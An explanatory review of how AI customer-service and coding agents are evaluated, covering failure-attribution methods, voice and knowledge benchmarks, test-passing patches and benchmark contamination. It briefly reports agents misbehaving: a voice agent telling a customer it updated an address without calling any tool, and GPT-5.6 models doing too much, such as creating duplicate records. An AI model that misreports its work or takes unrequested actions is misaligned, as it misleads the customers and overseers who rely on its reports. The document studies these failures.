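AgentRx gives an LLM judge a list of violated constraints as evidence. A language model first turns the tool descriptions and the company's policy into constraints, then adds new ones at each step based on what has happened so far. Each constraint states when it applies and what must then be true. For example, after an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, a constraint required that number to match a recount of the options in the tool's output. Programs check some constraints and a language model checks the rest. The judge then reads the violations together with the trajectory and picks the first step that explains the failure.

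This is the only one of these methods whose developers measured step accuracy on τ-bench. They labelled 39 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, with a median length of 36 steps. With GPT-5 as the judge, adding the list of violations raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%, a gain of about five runs, and reduced the average error from 5.4 steps to 3.8. They tried several versions on the same runs and 42.7% was the best result, so accuracy on new runs would probably be slightly lower. A cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once cost 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

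A step may contain a real violation without being the cause of the failure. In a Magentic-One run, the system wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that assumption. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51.

### Methods that need few labels or none

Some newer methods look for steps that are statistically unusual. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained their method, OAT, on only 100 successful runs. A language model converts each step into a vector, and a small network learns to reconstruct the path that these vectors follow over a run. In a failed run, each step gets an anomaly score

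eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

where hₜ is the step's vector and ĥₜ is the network's reconstruction. OAT flags steps whose score is higher than nearly all scores in a separate set of successful runs.

Yeh and colleagues reject the counterfactual definition because several errors often combine to cause a failure, and annotators can't rerun a trajectory with a perfect correction. They instead count every contributing error that the agent never corrected, which would correctly include both errors in Davis's run. OAT runs 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting methods, and its F1 scores were 20% higher on the kind of task it was trained on and 7% higher on others. However, an agent that handles a rare request correctly may also get a high score, because an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong.

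The most unusual step may also be a consequence of the mistake. A wrong click can lead to ten steps of failed recovery that look stranger than the click itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without knowing which step was at fault. Since most steps in a failed run are still normal, it finds the patterns that the steps' vectors share and gives a high score S to steps that fit them poorly. It then passes part of each score back to earlier steps:

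new score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Bᵢ is a weighted average of the scores of all later steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Bᵢ counts. The weights come from the language model's attention, which indicates how much each later step draws on step i. Because Bᵢ is an average, for the second-to-last step it always equals the last step's score, however weak the link between the two steps.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. OAT found it in 16.7% and 10.1% in the same test, but it was designed to flag sets of steps. SOAP needs some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings using labels for a fifth of the runs in each dataset.

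*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the faulty step without any additional training. It compares how probable a step is under a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the step became less probable, the training discouraged it, so it is likely a mistake. On Who&When, this method did nearly as well as one trained for the task.

*Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) describes AFANet, which represents a run as a graph. Each message is a node linked to the messages before and after it and to other messages from the same agent. A small neural network then predicts which agents were at fault and what type of error they made, but not the step at which it happened. On the dataset it was trained on, its F1 score for naming agents was 74.2%, compared with 42.0% for the best proprietary model tested. On Who&When, its score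 fell to 37.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.6%. The network seems to have learned patterns specific to its training data. Naming the agent also doesn't help diagnose a τ-bench run, because there is only one agent.

### Whether models encode the step without reporting it

Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activations contain more information about the decisive step than its answers do. They recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the decisive step from them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt. They conclude that models encode the answer but don't output it.

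The probe had an advantage, though, because it learned from labelled runs and the prompted model did not. It may have learned which positions or kinds of step usually cause failures in Who&When. A classifier given only each step's position and speaker would show how much of the gap this explains.

The researchers also intervened in the model. They identified attention heads that focus on the decisive step, took the step these heads pointed to most often, and used it to steer the heads that write the answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones. Asking a leading model still works better than any of the probes, all of which read models with at most 7 billion parameters.

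### When experts disagree about the cause

All these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the human label is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption with MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, and explained why. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. Experts can reasonably disagree if, for example, one thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another thinks it was acceptable to start by writing code.

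This disagreement limits how high even an excellent method can score. If two steps are equally defensible in 40% of runs, a method that always picks a defensible step will match the label in only 80% of them overall. For this reason, In and colleagues sampled each model three times and compared the resulting ranking of steps with the experts' ranking. All the models did far better than chance, and combining models from different companies worked best.

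They go too far in blaming earlier poor results on the benchmarks, because they used newer models and a different measure, so their results can't show how much the labels mattered. Their experts could also mark any number of steps and had no shared standard for what the agents should have done. With a common checklist, the three annotators in AgentRx reached an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. A strict rule makes labels consistent, but it may not pick the most useful step to fix.

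Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They label one primary cause and, where needed, an ordered chain of other contributing steps. This suits the airline run with the invented payment, where one error led to the next, but fits Davis's run less well because the two errors there are independent.

### Actions that change the database

Another approach is to find which kinds of step tend to decide the outcome. For SABER, their safeguard for agents, Cuadron and colleagues compared τ-bench runs with successful reference runs. They counted how many more or fewer actions each run contained than the reference run, with separate counts for actions that change the database, such as a refund, and those that don't, such as a search. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each extra or missing action changes the odds of success.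 An odds ratio of 0.13 means the odds fall to 13% of what they were.

| Model | Airline: changing / other actions | Retail: changing / other actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 / 0.96 | 0.35 / 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.09 / 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.91 |

If GPT-5 had a 75% chance of success on an airline task, one extra or missing change to the database would reduce it to 28%, while one extra or missing search would reduce it only to 74%. Actions that change the database make up only 14% to 18% of steps, so SABER's requests for confirmation don't interrupt the user too often.

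These figures don't show that the mistakes began at those steps. τ-bench grades the database, so an extra refund will nearly always fail the run, while an extra search can't because it doesn't change the database. The agent may have issued the refund because it misread a search result much earlier. The regression also misses actions with the wrong details, such as a refund to the wrong card, because they don't change the count.

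### When the user caused the failure

Most of these methods were developed on logs in which agents work on a question without a user. In a conversation, the decisive step may be the user's. If Rossi had named both items when the agent asked what he wanted to exchange, the run would probably have succeeded, and his reply came before any of the agent's mistakes. But the simulated user was following its prompt, which told it not to reveal everything at once. An attribution method therefore needs to judge the agent against the policy and the user against the task instruction, which real customers don't have.

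Blaming only the agent for a failure can be badly wrong, because the simulated user also makes mistakes. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated user worked through 500 workflows with an assistant, and 137 of the workflows failed. The assistant picked the right tool 99.98% of the time and the right details 99.67% of the time. Half of the deviations that an LLM judge found were the user skipping steps, doing them out of order or switching to a fallback too early.

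When real people played the user in τ-bench, Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 21% of failed runs to the user. They used GPT-5.6 Terra to identify the main cause of each failure, and a researcher reviewed samples to refine the categories. Leaving out failures caused by the user or the test environment raised the agent's success rate from 61% to 75%, which implies that the agent caused only about half of the failures.

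Few methods report who was at fault in this way. The judge in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, receives the policy, the user's instruction and the expected actions. It lists each error with its turn, its severity and whether the agent or the user made it. This would let a developer set aside the user's errors before looking for the agent's decisive step.

### What accuracy to expect

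Accuracy depends heavily on the length and type of the run. The table shows some of the best results for each kind of data.

| Failed runs | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud incidents, median 3 steps | *AgentRx* with GPT-5 | 82.5% |
| Who&When, short, average 9 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long, average 29 steps | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) | 39.3% |
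| τ-bench retail, median 36 steps | *AgentRx* with GPT-5 | 42.7% |

The τ-bench figure is the most relevant to a customer service agent. It means the method picks the wrong step more often than the right one, though with only 39 runs the margin of error is about ±15 points. The newest models might do better, as they do on Who&When. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) still lists finding the root cause in long runs as an open problem.

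A developer can start reading at the suggested step, which may save some of the 20 minutes annotators needed for each τ-bench run. Totals over many runs can also be useful when single verdicts are unreliable. On the Magentic-One runs, all three original prompting strategies correctly identified the agent that was most often at fault.

However, totals don't correct a mistake that a method makes every time. The most common cause of the τ-bench failures in AgentRx, accounting for a third of them, was that the agent lacked information the user had not yet given. AgentRx never labelled this cause correctly in the two versions for which the researchers report results by cause. A developer who relied on its totals would work on the agent's other errors and overlook the questions the agent should have asked.

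## What a benchmark score says about real use

Fixing the errors that such methods find should raise an agent's benchmark score, but a company wants to know whether its customers will get better service. That depends on the score's external validity, which is how well a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. An agent may handle every τ-bench request correctly and still fail when customers phone instead of typing, when the rules are spread over hundreds of documents, or when a customer suggests a bad solution. Replacing simulated users with people, as two τ-bench studies did, tests only one of the differences between the benchmark and real use.

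### From typing to talking

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer calls by replacing the typed messages in 278 τ²-bench tasks with live speech. The tools, policies and databases stay the same. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines, and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud in one of seven voices. Sound travels in both directions in 200-millisecond slices, so either side can interrupt the other. The grader still compares databases, but an LLM judge checks what the agent told the customer.

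Each agent took calls under two conditions. In the clean condition, customers with American accents spoke without background noise and waited their turn. In the realistic condition, customers had various accents and called from noisy places over a connection that dropped bits of audio. They also coughed, interrupted, said "hold on" to someone else, or murmured "mm-hmm" while the agent was talking. The table shows success rates. For the voice agents, it gives the rate on clean calls first, then the rate on realistic calls.

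| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| xAI, speech | 48% / 39% | 46% / 36% | 58% / 40% | 51% / 38% |
| OpenAI, speech | 71% / 45% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 21% | 49% / 35% |
| Google, speech | 45% / 30% | 28% / 30% | 20% / 18% | 31% / 26% |

Even on clean calls, the best voice agent was 34 points behind GPT-5. This gap reflects reasoning time as well as speech, because GPT-5 can reason for as long as it needs before answering, while a voice agent has to respond almost at once. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, was only 3 points ahead of the best voice agent. Comparing clean and realistic calls is fairer because the agent stays the same. The realistic conditions lowered the three agents' scores by 5 to 14 points.

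On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also tested each difficulty separately. Accents lowered the average success rate by 10 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. xAI's agent lost 18 points with accents and Google's lost 1, so the same caller might get much worse service from one agent than from another. The accents were synthetic, though, and the figures are rough. xAI's agent succeeded 30% of the time with accents alone but 39% in the realistic condition, which combines accents with all the other difficulties.

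Two raters examined 91 failed calls, all on tasks that agents had mostly passed in text or on clean calls. The most common obstacle was the identity check, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them out. But of the 77 failures the raters attributed to the agent, faulty logic caused 29 and mishearing caused 26. One agent said it had updated a shipping address without calling any tool.

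According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The last 29 points came within about two months, with a new xAI voice model that reasons before it answers. This suggests that much of the original gap with the best text agents was due to missing reasoning rather than to speech. That gap is now about 18 points, but it could be wider with real callers. Simulated callers read a transcript of the agent's words, so they never mishear, and they are more patient than people.

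### Rules spread over many documents

In the older τ-bench domains, the agent's prompt contains the whole policy, but in banking the agent has to search 698 documents for the rules. *τ-Knowledge* reports that its 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after finding them in the documents.

In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that does what the customer asks will fail.

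The best score at the benchmark's release was 25.5%, while leading models routinely exceed 80% in the older domains. When the researchers gave agents the necessary documents directly, so they didn't have to search, the best score rose to 39.7%. Searching therefore explains only a small part of the difference from the older domains. Most of it comes from the tasks, which involve more complicated rules that affect each other.

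A success rate also doesn't show how long customers wait. When both models searched the documents through a command line, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long. Reliability is low too. In the later results on Sierra's *τ-Knowledge* page, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on a single try but had a pass^4 of only 20.6%.

Real company documents are probably messier than these. Language models wrote most of the text from a single consistent database, and two reviewers checked that the documents contained enough information for every task. In τ^τ-Bench, where an AI system has to build the agent, Shi and colleagues instead spread the rules over emails, call recordings, spreadsheets and other records. In some tasks, the system can learn certain rules only by asking a simulated client. On the largest set of banking records, the AI systems mostly searched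 by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. The agents they built passed about 1% of the test conversations.

Benchmark scores can also be too low. An expert who knew all the rules built agents that passed 79.8% of the banking conversations in τ^τ-Bench. The top banking score on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard is 51.3%. The two tests differ, and Shi and colleagues report the best expert-built agent for each task, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, a company that designs its agent carefully may get much better results from a model than the leaderboard suggests.

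### Passing a test and doing acceptable work

An automatic grader checks only what its developers thought to check. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, shows how much this matters in software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the unit tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

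The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them again. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points below the test score on average, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, which the tests should have caught.

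These results don't mean that half of the agents' work was useless. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after review. A single comment might have fixed some of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

METR relates this gap to its finding in early 2025 that open-source developers doing real work were slower when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that passes half the tests may still slow its user down if someone has to check and repair everything it writes.

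Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people rather than automatic graders judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

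A human judge can reject work for a flaw that the answer key doesn't cover, or accept a good solution that nobody anticipated. This makes the index better evidence about paid work than a set of unit tests. But human judgment is slow, expensive and less consistent. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the patches their projects had already accepted. The index is also based on finished work, so it provides little evidence about how an agent deals with a customer in conversation.

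### Tasks that models may already know

Public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the frontier models tested could reproduce, for at least some tasks, the human-written bug fixes used as the benchmark's answer key. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorized answers, which won't help with a company's own code.

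The τ-bench tasks have been public since 2024. In an ordinary run, the agent gains little from remembering the airline's baggage rules, because they are already in its prompt. It would gain much more from remembering the correct actions for Yusuf Rossi's order. In τ^τ-Bench, however, finding the rules is a large part of the work, so an AI system that remembered them could skip that part.

This is why Shi and colleagues replaced the policy values in the airline and retail domains. They also renamed the companies and changed the databases, business records and correct outcomes to match. An AI system that relies on its memory of the public version will now build an agent that follows the wrong rules. Shi and colleagues kept the telecom and banking values because they had seen far less memorization there.

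In the rebuilt domains, the expert-built agents passed 82.3% of airline conversations and 84.0% of retail conversations. The top scores on the public versions are about 90% in both domains, less than 8 points higher, so memorized policy values probably don't account for much of those scores. Running the same agent on both versions would be a better test, but it still wouldn't measure all the effects of familiarity, since a model may also have learned from the public tasks what kinds of requests to expect.

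### Finishing a task and helping a person

All these measurements assume that the user's goal is fixed. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often wrong, because people discover what they want as they work. They describe a data scientist who asks for an analysis and gets a finished report with hundreds of lines of code. The report meets the request, but it is so hard to digest that the data scientist misses its incorrect assumptions. In another example, a student gets step-by-step answers to a maths assignment, hands it in and then does badly on the next test.

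One proposal is to measure how an agent's usefulness grows with the effort the user puts in. Effort could be the number of turns the user takes or the amount of text the user has to read. The proposal takes the highest value the user and agent reach together at any point in each task and averages it over all tasks. It also includes the refinement gain, which is how much the result improves after the first full draft.

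Suppose one agent's first travel plan is worth 0.6 out of 1 and never improves, while another's starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.8 after the user's feedback. A test that grades only the first plan would rank the first agent higher, even though the second has the higher overall value and a refinement gain of 0.3. When Shen and colleagues tested agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning, extra effort by the user often brought little or no improvement over an agent working alone.

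The argument is convincing for open-ended work, but less so for customer service, where a user like Mei Davis just wants her refund. Shen and colleagues want agents to sustain longer interactions where the task calls for them, whereas progress per turn, one of the measures from Chong and colleagues, rewards agents that finish quickly. Whether a longer or shorter interaction is better depends on the task. Scoring an agent by its highest value also hides later damage, since an agent that improves a plan to 0.8 and then ruins it would still get 0.8.

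### Whether a correct ranking is enough

A benchmark, like a simulated user, may rank models correctly even if its scores are unrealistic, and a developer choosing between two models needs only the ranking. METR notes that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models, and τ-Voice provides some support for this. Realistic calls lowered nearly every score, but the three voice agents ranked in the same order as on clean calls in all three domains.

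However, the agents' ranking depended on the domain. OpenAI's voice agent was far ahead of xAI's in retail and far behind it in telecom, so a company that sells phone plans could choose the wrong agent by relying on retail scores.

Rankings can also change when agents receive misleading suggestions. *XYEval* (2026) reran the τ²-bench tasks with such suggestions added, like those of a customer who insists on the wrong remedy. The table gives success rates without and with the suggestions.

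| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.0% / 64.0% | 88.6% / 79.0% | 93.0% / 94.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0% / 52.0% | 89.5% / 78.1% | 87.7% / 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% / 44.0% | 85.1% / 58.8% | 97.4% / 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.0% / 42.0% | 87.7% / 66.7% | 96.5% / 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.0% / 42.0% | 80.7% / 53.5% | 92.1% / 65.8% |

On the ordinary airline tasks, the five models are within 6 points of each other, or three tasks out of 50. With misleading suggestions, they are 22 points apart, and Gemini 3.7 Flash drops from a tie for first place to a tie for last. The ranking on retail tasks hardly changes. When all the leading models score well on a benchmark, small differences determine their order, and its scores may not reflect large differences in how the models handle misleading suggestions.

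Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent benchmarks. But on 711 business workflows that Toloka had kept private, every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5 one. The newer models often found the right information and then did too much, for example by creating duplicate records. Toloka sells evaluations, so it benefits from showing that public benchmarks are not enough. Its private workflows are also a benchmark, so they don't directly measure performance in live use.

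Even a correct ranking isn't enough for a company to decide whether to use an agent at all. xAI's agent was the best of the three voice agents in the original τ-Voice comparison, but it failed 62% of realistic calls. To decide whether an agent is good enough, a company needs to know how often it fails with the company's own customers and what each failure costs.

None of these comparisons shows whether a higher benchmark rank leads to better results with live customers. τ-Voice uses simulated callers, and METR's maintainers reviewed old problems. A direct test would randomly assign real customers to different agents and compare how many requests each agent resolves. If one agent resolves 80% of requests and another resolves 85%, the test would need about 900 customers per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the test with several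 agents would show whether their ranking with real customers matches their ranking on the benchmark.
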